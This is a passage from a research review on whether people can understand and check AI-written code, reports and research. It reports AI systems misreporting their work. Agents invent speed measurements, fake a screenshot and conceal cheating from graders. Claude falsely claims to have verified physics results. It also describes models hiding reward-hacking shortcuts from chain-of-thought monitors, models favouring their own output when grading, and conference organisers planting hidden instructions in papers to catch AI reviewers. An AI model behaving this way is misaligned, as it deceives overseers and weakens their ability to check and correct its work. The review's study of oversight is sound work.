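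That quiz also showed that using an agent can hide differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students with more background knowledge built more accurate games, whereas almost all agent users built accurate ones. The agent users with more background knowledge still understood their games better, but a teacher or employer could not have seen this from the finished games alone.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits file by file scored 78% on comprehension, while those who accepted edits by typing the next prompt scored 62%. The reviewers had also done better on the background quiz, but their comprehension score was still below the chatbot group's average. This fits the view that reviewing code teaches people less than writing it, although only seven students ever reviewed this way.

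### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be chance. Qiao and colleagues found a small drop of 0.59 points out of 15. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between students' two scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.1. A loss of 2.3 points is 15% of the marks, about the same as the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. So the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm.

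The tests also covered different material. Oertel and colleagues asked about the programs that participants had just produced, much of which the AI had written, and so did Balepur and colleagues. Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about an application that neither the students nor Copilot had written. AI assistance would probably make less difference there, because the students had to learn most of that code by reading it in either condition.

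How much people took part explains the differences within each study better than authorship alone. In the Rostock experiment, participants needed 46 seconds less per error in AI-assisted code than in unseen code, even though the AI had written much of it. Writing a program by hand saved them only another nine seconds. People evidently learned a good deal by describing the problem, trying the answer and fitting it into the program. Some of the time saved must come simply from having seen the code before, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Shen and Tamkin's finding about retyping and the behaviour of the better-scoring students with Copilot also suggest that participation matters more than authorship.

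In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 at work. Developers understood code better if they had written it themselves, but also if it followed conventions their team shared. Seniority did not seem to matter. This was not a controlled experiment, but it is plausible that shared conventions help, since people can follow unfamiliar code more easily when they know how their team normally does things.

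What people expect to do with the code may also affect how well they understand it. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which people who used an external aid instead of their memory did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming, nearly all of the harm disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. Two of the coding experiments, by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, also kept the comprehension test secret until people had finished programming. Only 16% of Balepur and colleagues' students had expected to extend or modify their program later. A developer who knows they will be on call for a piece of code might pay more attention to it than a student earning course credit.

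None of these studies has yet shown that people understand less after using an agent than after using an ordinary chat assistant that will write the whole solution on request. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than chat because an agent requires even less of its user, so they argued that their own result was probably a lower limit on the harm. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues is consistent with this, but their chatbot refused to write programs. If understanding depends on participation, someone who pastes in complete answers from a chat may understand no more than someone who uses an agent.

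The timing of the tests explains little of the disagreement, because they all took place directly after the work or later in the same session. In practice, though, a longer delay could change the size of the effect. Participants in the Rostock experiment found many errors by remembering lines they had written within the previous hour or two. As that memory fades, the advantage of having written the code may shrink. But knowledge gained by struggling with a problem might last longer than knowledge gained by reading the answer, in which case the advantage would grow. Finding out which happens would require testing people weeks or months later.

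### From short tasks to large systems

A single Java method or a small game has very little history, so its author doesn't need to know why an earlier team rejected a simpler design, or which other system will fail if a number changes format. The application in Qiao and colleagues' study is closer to a program with a history, but students worked on it for only an hour. The case of Naur's compiler suggests that people may manage with such a program until they need to change its structure. The experiments include almost no questions about the reasons for design choices and none about whether the evidence for those choices was sound, which are two of the four things that somebody has to understand in AI development.

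The effects might also build up over time, which an hour-long task can't show. A developer who half understands one change is less able to judge the next. But maintaining a system also teaches people about it, because they return to the same code and have to explain its failures. The experiments gave people very little chance to learn this way. They also tested individuals who had no colleague to ask. A team can understand more than any of its members, so testing a team's understanding requires different measures.

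The participants also started with no knowledge of the code, so the experiments are relevant to newcomers and to the worry that they will never acquire the skills to supervise AI, although one session is weak evidence about a whole career. None of the experiments tested experienced developers on a system they already knew well, which is the situation in Ginac's payment example.

These experiments mostly compare people's understanding of the same task done with or without AI, but in practice, developers with AI take on more tasks. At the average speeds in the Rostock experiment, an hour of programming would yield about 2.4 methods by hand or 4.1 with the AI chat. If each method contained four errors, and people found them at the rates in the experiment, those working by hand would find 8.6 errors and miss 1.1, while those using the chat would find 13.2 and miss 3.3. People using the chat would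 understand more code in total but overlook about three times as many errors. This is only a calculation, and it ignores the time spent searching for errors, but it matches the pattern in the simple model of reading and writing rates.

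## Tests of AI-written summaries and explanations

When people can't read all the work an AI system produces, they usually read an AI-written account of it. An engineer may read an agent's two-paragraph report instead of the 2,000 lines of code behind it, and a research lead may read a summary of forty experiments instead of the results. Readers can rely on such an account only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the result. An account can be unfaithful because it contains a false statement or omits something important.

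Researchers have tested three kinds of AI-written account. Summaries condense a document or a set of results. Agent reports describe what the agent did during a task. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer or act.

### Summaries of research

A summary can make a finding sound more general than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

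One of the abstracts reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. At weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. That sentence leaves out the doses, the length of the trial and the finding on body mass index. A doctor who hoped the drug would also help a patient lose weight would need to know that finding.

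Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one when the prompt was a plain request for a summary, and when it also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
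| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Overall, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary had a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction backfires in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. They recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the originals. However, 40 of the 100 summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a broad conclusion, twice as many as among the abstracts, and this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

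Peters and Chin-Yee also had three of the models summarize the full articles, and compared the results with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate than the experts, might have done no better than the models.

The test is strict enough to count changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening a claim, though the change would mislead few readers. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A patient who wants to know roughly what a drug does may be better off with a summary that leaves out the doses. The test is also lenient, because a summary can pass while omitting a serious weakness in a study, as long as it doesn't broaden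 the conclusion. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current models.

The conditions of an experiment are often what AI developers most need to know. Suppose filtering the training data a certain way improved a small model in two runs. If the summary reads "the filter improves models", the team might use the filter on a model a thousand times larger without realising that nobody has tried it at that scale. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, warn that unquantified statements like this are especially risky when readers interpret them differently. The person who ran the experiment might take the sentence to describe only the two runs, while a colleague takes it as a general rule.

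### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent's report is harder to check than a summary of a published paper, because the agent may be the only one that has seen the work. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to summarize the record of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as an unfinished feature. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's safety report, Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

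That is a large improvement. Since every session in the test contains a failure, the rate in ordinary work should be even lower. But a test can only include failures that its designers thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its safety tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

*Why do models task game*, a study published on the Alignment Forum, examined agents' reports in more detail. In one test, an agent had to get a chart-drawing program to run in under 150 milliseconds without changing how the charts looked. A script measured the speed and compared the charts with the originals, but the automatic checks on submitted changes did not run this script. The agent was supposed to submit its work only if it succeeded.

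In one session with the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the script gave erratic timings. The agent ran smaller measurements of its own, then wrote in its description of the change that the script had shown a time under 150 milliseconds. When the researchers replayed this last step, the agent invented a measurement in 38 of 100 replays. An automated reviewer then asked whether anyone had verified the speed, and the agent answered with invented figures in 109 of 691 replays.

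In another session, the agent met the time limit by simplifying a calculation that set the charts' colours, and only 7.7% of the coloured segments then matched the originals. When asked whether anyone had verified the output, it gave a misleading answer in 39 of 100 replays. In one of these, it correctly said that the shapes matched exactly and called the new colours an intentional trade-off, but it did not say plainly that the charts had failed the comparison.

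The researchers chose these sessions because something had gone wrong in them, so the replays don't show how often agents mislead people in everyday work. Cheating of the second kind occurred in only 2 of 77 sessions. In a test with a less unusual starting point, DeepSeek had to add a dark colour scheme to a website and take a screenshot for the user to review. The screenshot tool did not work, and in 22 of 175 runs the agent made a fake image without telling the user.

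Reading the agent's reasoning would often not have helped, because before a false report it typically contained something like "Let me summarize what I've done", with no sign of a plan to deceive. The study suggests that models may have learned in training to write reports that sound good, without planning to deceive. By contrast, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent whose reasoning showed it recognising a rule, deciding to break it and discussing hiding this from the user.

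### Reasoning written during the work

Written reasoning is useful to developers because models often write openly about what they are doing, including when they misbehave. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe reading this reasoning as an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but say that changes in training could make it less effective. The reasoning is output from the network, not a recording of its computation, so training can change it like any other output.

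In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the score without doing the task, such as code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

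*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that a model wrote less about its shortcuts over the course of a run. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

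Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By this estimate, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The model must therefore also have used fewer of the telltale words when it discussed a shortcut.

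In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect on a frontier model could be larger or smaller. The result fits an earlier one from OpenAI. *CoT Monitoring* describes training that rewarded a model for reasoning that showed no sign of cheating. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

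Even a reward that has nothing to do with honesty can make a model's reasoning harder to read. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips and lost points for long reasoning. It began to use abbreviations, and the researchers could no longer be sure what it was working out. A company that wants readable reasoning therefore also has to watch for rewards that make it less readable indirectly.

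Such accidents also make it harder to understand later models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that developers might see a model misbehave and, misled by its reasoning, wrongly decide the misbehavior was a mistake. If they use that model's reasoning to start training the next one, the next model may also learn to produce misleading reasoning.

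*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor could, and has more control over what it writes. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told it to do so.

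### A correct summary that omits what the reviewer needed

A report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. One test in *Why do models task game* gives a model the record of a session in which it made a search service faster but made one test fail, then asks it to describe the change. The following example uses the same situation with invented details.

A company asks an agent to speed up the search page for its internal documents. The agent stores the results of every search for ten minutes, so repeated searches don't have to query the database. The average response time falls from 900 milliseconds to 150. The agent then runs the tests, and 211 pass but one fails. The failing test removes a user's permission to read a document, immediately repeats an earlier search, and checks that the document no longer appears in the results. The document still appears because the agent's program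 is showing the stored results.

The agent accurately reports that it now stores search results for ten minutes, that the average response time has fallen from 900 milliseconds to 150, that the results look the same as before, and that 211 tests pass. A busy reviewer could time a few searches, look at the results page, confirm the number of passing tests and approve the change. But the reviewer also needed to know that someone removed from a confidential project can still find its documents for up to ten minutes afterwards.

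Many companies automatically block a change that fails a test, which would prevent this mistake. But sometimes the relevant test is switched off, as the chart comparison was in the DeepSeek experiment.

### Illusions of understanding

The reviewer in this example would probably feel well informed, because the report explains what changed and why it helped, and gives no sign that anything is missing.

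The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how some of them worked. People's ratings fell after they tried. People were much less overconfident about plain facts, such as the capitals of countries. This is probably because they know at once whether they can name a capital, but can mistake a rough idea of a mechanism for a full explanation until they have to give one.

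In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three "illusions of understanding" that would keep scientists from noticing. Scientists may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do because a tool predicts or explains it well. They may believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool is objective, although it reflects the views of its makers and of the people whose data it was trained on.

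The illusion about hypotheses is easy to imagine in AI research. If agents run hundreds of experiments a week and rank them by benchmark score, a team will have tried only ideas that an agent can test quickly and a benchmark can measure. The team may still feel that it has tried everything, even though these experiments would miss an idea that works only in very large models.

Messeri and Crockett based their argument on earlier psychology research and did not measure how well scientists who use AI understand their work. The experiment with zips and toilets did not involve AI, but it suggests a simple test, which is to have readers explain the work without looking at the report. Some teams now quiz developers on a code change before the change is approved.

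### The circularity problem

A reviewer who distrusts the feeling of understanding still has to find out what a report or explanation left out. Checking a claim in a report may take only a minute, because the reviewer knows what to look up. To find an omission, the reviewer has to know what is in the full record, which the report was supposed to save them from reading.

A model's written reasoning is harder to check than a summary of an agent's session, because the full record of the session consists of commands and files that a person could read. To check whether the reasoning reports what produced the model's answer, someone would need an independent account of the computation in the network, and interpretability methods can supply only parts of one.

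Researchers test AI-written summaries and explanations in cases where they can find out the truth some other way. Peters and Chin-Yee had the original texts. The team that studied DeepSeek designed the task and could see every command, and Google could look for signs of shortcuts in the solutions. So these tests are easiest to run on work that people could have understood without the AI's account. If a finding is based on thousands of experiments that only agents have looked at, there may be nobody who can judge the summary.

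### Spot checks

People can learn how far to trust an AI's reports by checking a random sample. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 reports conceal a serious problem, and a reviewer picks 50 reports at random and compares each with the full record. If the reviewer recognises every problem in those records, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The sample is therefore likely to reveal that the reports are unreliable, but on average 47 or 48 of the 50 problems will remain undiscovered. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the sample, as many as 6% of all the reports could still be bad.

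Telling a model that its work will be reviewed may also improve its behaviour, depending on what the reviewer looks at. In another experiment from *Why do models task game*, a model had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by reading a file that contained the answer. It cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When the researchers told it that a grader would review all its commands, it cheated much less. When they told it that the grader would review only a log of its guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs, and in 26 of those it also invented log entries. When they asked it to write a summary for the grader, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs and concealed the cheating in 46 of those 50 summaries. Spot checks should therefore use records that the agent cannot write or edit.

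### Independent models

A second model can read the full record, which people don't have time to do, and look for anything the report omits. *CoT Monitoring* found that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one. Using a second model is probably the only way to check every report at the current volume of work.

The second model needs its own access to the evidence. In the DeepSeek experiment, the automated reviewer asked good questions but had to rely on the agent for answers. In one replay, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the reviewer could not verify the speed. The two models may also share a weakness. Most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested tended to overgeneralise, and a checker with that tendency might not object to an overgeneralised summary.

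People can measure how good the checker is by planting problems in the records they give it and counting how many it finds. This avoids part of the circularity, since people only need to understand the problems they planted, not all the work. But the result only applies to similar problems, and the ones nobody would think to plant may be the hardest to find.

### Explanations that make testable predictions

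A good explanation has consequences that a reviewer can test without reading the code. If a search page became faster because it uses stored results, repeated searches should be much faster and new searches should take as long as before. If new searches are faster too, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Written reasoning can be tested the same way. When a model writes that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income, someone can raise the income, change nothing else, and see whether the decision changes. Guan and colleagues include such interventions among their three types of test for whether reasoning is informative.

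A successful prediction supports an explanation's claims but does not show that the explanation is complete. In the search example, every prediction about speed would come true, yet the confidential documents would still be visible. To find that problem, the reviewer would have to ask what happens when a document or a permission changes within the ten minutes. Anyone who has worked with stored results would probably think of this, since the best-known drawback of storing results is that they go out of date. The agent's report has enough information to prompt the question, but only for a reader who already knows how such systems fail.

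## Field records of how much AI output people can review

Checking an AI system's work takes an expert's time, even if the expert reads only a sample. Software projects, scientific conferences and individual researchers keep records of how many submissions arrive, how long people take to review them and what they decide. These records cover months of real work rather than an hour in a laboratory, but very few measure what the reviewers understood.

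### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for the configuration files that direct Cursor's behaviour, and used the date the first such file appeared in a project as the date the project adopted Cursor. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, to avoid mistaking a trend across all of GitHub for an effect of Cursor.

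In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, in which a program scans code for likely faults, rose by 30%, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 42%. Both stayed up. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code, but the code was about 9% more complex even after He and colleagues adjusted for its size. These teams therefore had more code to review and probably reviewed it more slowly, because complex code usually takes longer to read.

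The figures don't support the idea that the projects slowed down mainly because developers could no longer follow the code. By the study's estimates, complexity would have had to roughly quadruple to cancel the speed that Cursor added. He and colleagues think many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Some of the extra speed remained in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, and so were presumably still using it.

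Most of the projects were also small, with a median of three contributors. At least a quarter had no more than one, so there was often no second person to review changes. Agents have also improved a great deal since early 2025. A follow-up paper, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), studied projects that began to accept changes from more independent agents. It found large gains in speed only where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by more than a third, and both increases lasted.

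### Review times and approvals

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, used records from more than 10,000 developers to compare teams. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) reports that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, the average change was 154% larger, and reviews took 91% longer. If those averages can simply be multiplied, the heavy users merged about five times as much code. Each review covered about two and a half times as many lines in a little under twice the time.

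That looks like faster and shallower reading, but review time in such records usually runs from the review request to the approval, so it includes hours when nobody was looking at the change. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI.

Approval rates are no easier to interpret. In a study by Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 changes written with the agent Claude Code. The code may have been good, or the maintainers may have seen that the tests passed and looked no further. The time taken to approve a change can sometimes rule out careful reading. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to read, so someone who approves it after ten minutes has not read it closely. But if the approval comes the next day, the reviewer may have spent the time reading or doing something else.

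A growing review queue is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that agents are submitting more than people can review, but a queue also grows when a team decides to read more carefully, which improves the team's understanding of its code.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, is a well-documented case of people running out of time to check AI output. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme would stop on 31 January 2026.

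Stenberg had described how long it took to check reports in an earlier post, *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025). Each report occupied three or four of the project's seven security team members for half an hour to three hours. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described a genuine vulnerability. Even at the low end of those estimates, the team spent 30 person-hours checking reports for each genuine vulnerability. Stenberg judged that about a fifth of the reports were AI "slop", so AI caused only part of the wasted time.

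Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the payments. According to the Linux news site LWN, he first added a form on which people had to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to invent problems. Stenberg hoped people would keep reporting real flaws without payment, he said in remarks quoted in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

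*curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. In May 2026 the same page added an account of five supposed vulnerabilities reported by a more capable Anthropic model. The team confirmed one. Three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. One in five is a much better rate than one in twenty, but five findings are very few to judge by, and the team still had to investigate all of them.

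The curl team evidently understood its program well enough to tell real flaws from invented ones, but lacked time. The case is therefore good evidence of a limit on review capacity, but not of comprehension debt, which could have stayed the same throughout. Curl's reports also came from strangers who lost nothing by being wrong, whereas a company can decide how much its own agents submit.

### Conferences and preprints

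Machine-learning research depends on volunteers to review papers, and their workload was growing before AI could write a plausible paper. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, by its organisers' count, compared with about 9,500 in 2020. More than 20,000 people reviewed the 2025 submissions. Much of the growth reflects more people entering the field, and the totals don't show how much of the research or writing AI did.

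Some reviewers have turned to AI themselves. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) used word frequencies to estimate that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in conference reviews after ChatGPT's release, depending on the conference. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers used AI because they were short of time. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, had analyzed about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and classed 21% of them as entirely AI-generated.

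One of these figures is a share of text and the other is a share of whole reviews, so comparing them can't show how fast the practice has grown. They also don't show how many reviewers skipped the paper. One reviewer may read it closely and then have a model turn rough notes into paragraphs, while another may read only the abstract and write every word by hand.

Organisers have responded by limiting what they accept and policing how people review it. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Its moderators said AI had made such papers quick to write, and that they lacked the time to sort the good ones from the rest.

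The organisers of the 2026 ICML conference forbade some reviewers from using AI, then hid instructions in the papers telling any model asked for a review to include certain phrases. After finding these phrases in reviews, they rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. This method catches reviewers who paste in a model's review, but not those who write three careless sentences themselves.

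### The cost of checking one physics paper

Conference records rarely show how long it would take to check a result properly, but *Vibe physics* gives an unusually full account for one paper. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in the distribution of the spray's shape, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave only written instructions and edited no files directly. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

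After three days, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In a later plot, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because including it made the uncertainty band too wide, and then smoothed the curve. Claude also wrote that it had verified results when it had not.

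The worst mistake was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Once he had, a short instruction was enough for Claude to derive the missing part and redo the work.

Schwartz estimated that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude, over 270 sessions and 110 drafts. This includes planning and giving instructions as well as checking. He estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI. That is roughly 520 to 870 hours at 40 hours a week, so supervising Claude took perhaps a tenth of the time, even with careful review. Schwartz says he is learning constantly by working this way.

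But the saving depended on his expertise. Someone who had never done such a calculation would have had little reason to doubt the formula and might not have known which standard checks to request. Claude could run each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to use. Schwartz also notes that the kind of routine work he delegated is one of the main ways graduate students learn.

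An expert's attention still limits how many projects they can take on. Schwartz now typically runs four or five at once. If each needed 50 to 60 hours within two weeks, as this one did, he would have to work 100 to 150 hours a week. He doesn't try to keep that pace, and most of the ambitious problems he attempts fail, so he does not produce a paper every two weeks.

The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a similar pattern in another physics result. An internal OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a formula that ChatGPT had proposed. Four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. A machine-checked proof might have saved them some of the checking, but not the work of understanding the result. Both accounts come from successful projects involving leading experts, so they are a poor guide to how much human time an average result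 takes. In particular, they leave out the time people spend on AI-written results that turn out to be worthless.

### Whether AI reviewers relieve the limit

Schwartz saved work by having GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations first. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Agreement among all three was a good sign that a step was right, but Schwartz still found a few places where all three had missed terms.

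Reviewers also decide what is worth doing, which is harder to check than a calculation. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would pick it 77% of the time.

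With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The human figure is also approximate because often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs they could compare directly.

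The experts' disagreements are perhaps more important for review capacity. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion, along with keeping only strongly confident judgments, raised this to 68%, and removing close calls raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading. So the models did badly on cases that experts found relatively clear, and one expert's quick opinion on an ordinary batch of proposals may not be reliable either. Getting a reliable judgment took discussion among several people, which an overloaded team has no time for.

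A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave both the researchers and the model too little chance to think. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. More effort might well improve the scores. The models did better when the two proposals addressed different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 such pairs. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have paid too much attention to how directly each one answered it.

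A model can be good at other work and still judge research poorly. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

Models are getting much better at a related skill, designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open research problems and had them plan a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human expert's score with less than half the compute (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. In this test a model sees the result of each experiment and can change course, whereas in TASTE it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. If models improve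 faster at running experiments than at judging proposals, they will give human reviewers more results without doing much of the judging for them.

AI reviewers may also favour AI work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so. If a company used the same model to write and review work, the review would therefore be biased towards approval.

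In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. People then graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a human had submitted it, and that somebody would still have to find and fix each mistake.

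One of the mistakes shows why that takes expertise. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The reported figure was correct, as in the search-page example, but only a reader who asked about the setup would have seen the problem.

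Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so if Epoch had let them do the grading, it could have concluded that they were ready to replace its staff.

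People can already spend less time checking narrower work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A person can quickly see whether a chart's labels and values are right. The pilot experiment needed much more attention because its mistake was in the setup and the result looked like a discovery.

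## What developers and AI companies report about their own work

Epoch could grade its models' work against its own standards, but the grades don't measure how well its staff understood that work. The most direct evidence on understanding comes from developers who describe building software with AI, and from AI companies that publish figures and staff comments about their own work. This evidence is limited because people who have lost track of a system may not realise it, and companies choose what to release. Embarrassing admissions therefore deserve more weight, since an engineer gains little by admitting to not understanding a system.

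### Developers' accounts of losing track

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources on cognitive debt dated from February 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors.

Many of the writers blame how easy it is to accept code that looks good. One developer, describing a polished AI-assisted change, writes, "My lizard brain whispers: 'This seems fine.'" Others blame deadlines, because understanding code takes effort that accepting it does not. Another writer points out that some of a departing engineer's knowledge survives in notes and chat history, unlike whatever an agent worked out during a session.

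The trouble usually starts when someone has to change or repair the system. One source contrasts "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" with "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". Developers also describe avoiding parts of a program they no longer trust, which leaves the difficult parts to a small group. Newcomers learn more slowly because the colleague who submitted the code may not be able to explain it. Some developers also worry about security, since people who don't know how a system fits together can't easily work out how an attacker would get in.

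Tavantzis and colleagues did not count how many sources mentioned each problem, so their review can't show how common each one is. The search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which would mostly miss developers who use AI without trouble. The sources also influenced one another. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after a post by Storey popularised the term "cognitive debt". The review team, which included Storey, left out sources that only restated her position. But one phrase the team quotes as an example of developers mistaking cognitive debt for technical debt appears word for word in Storey's description of her student team.

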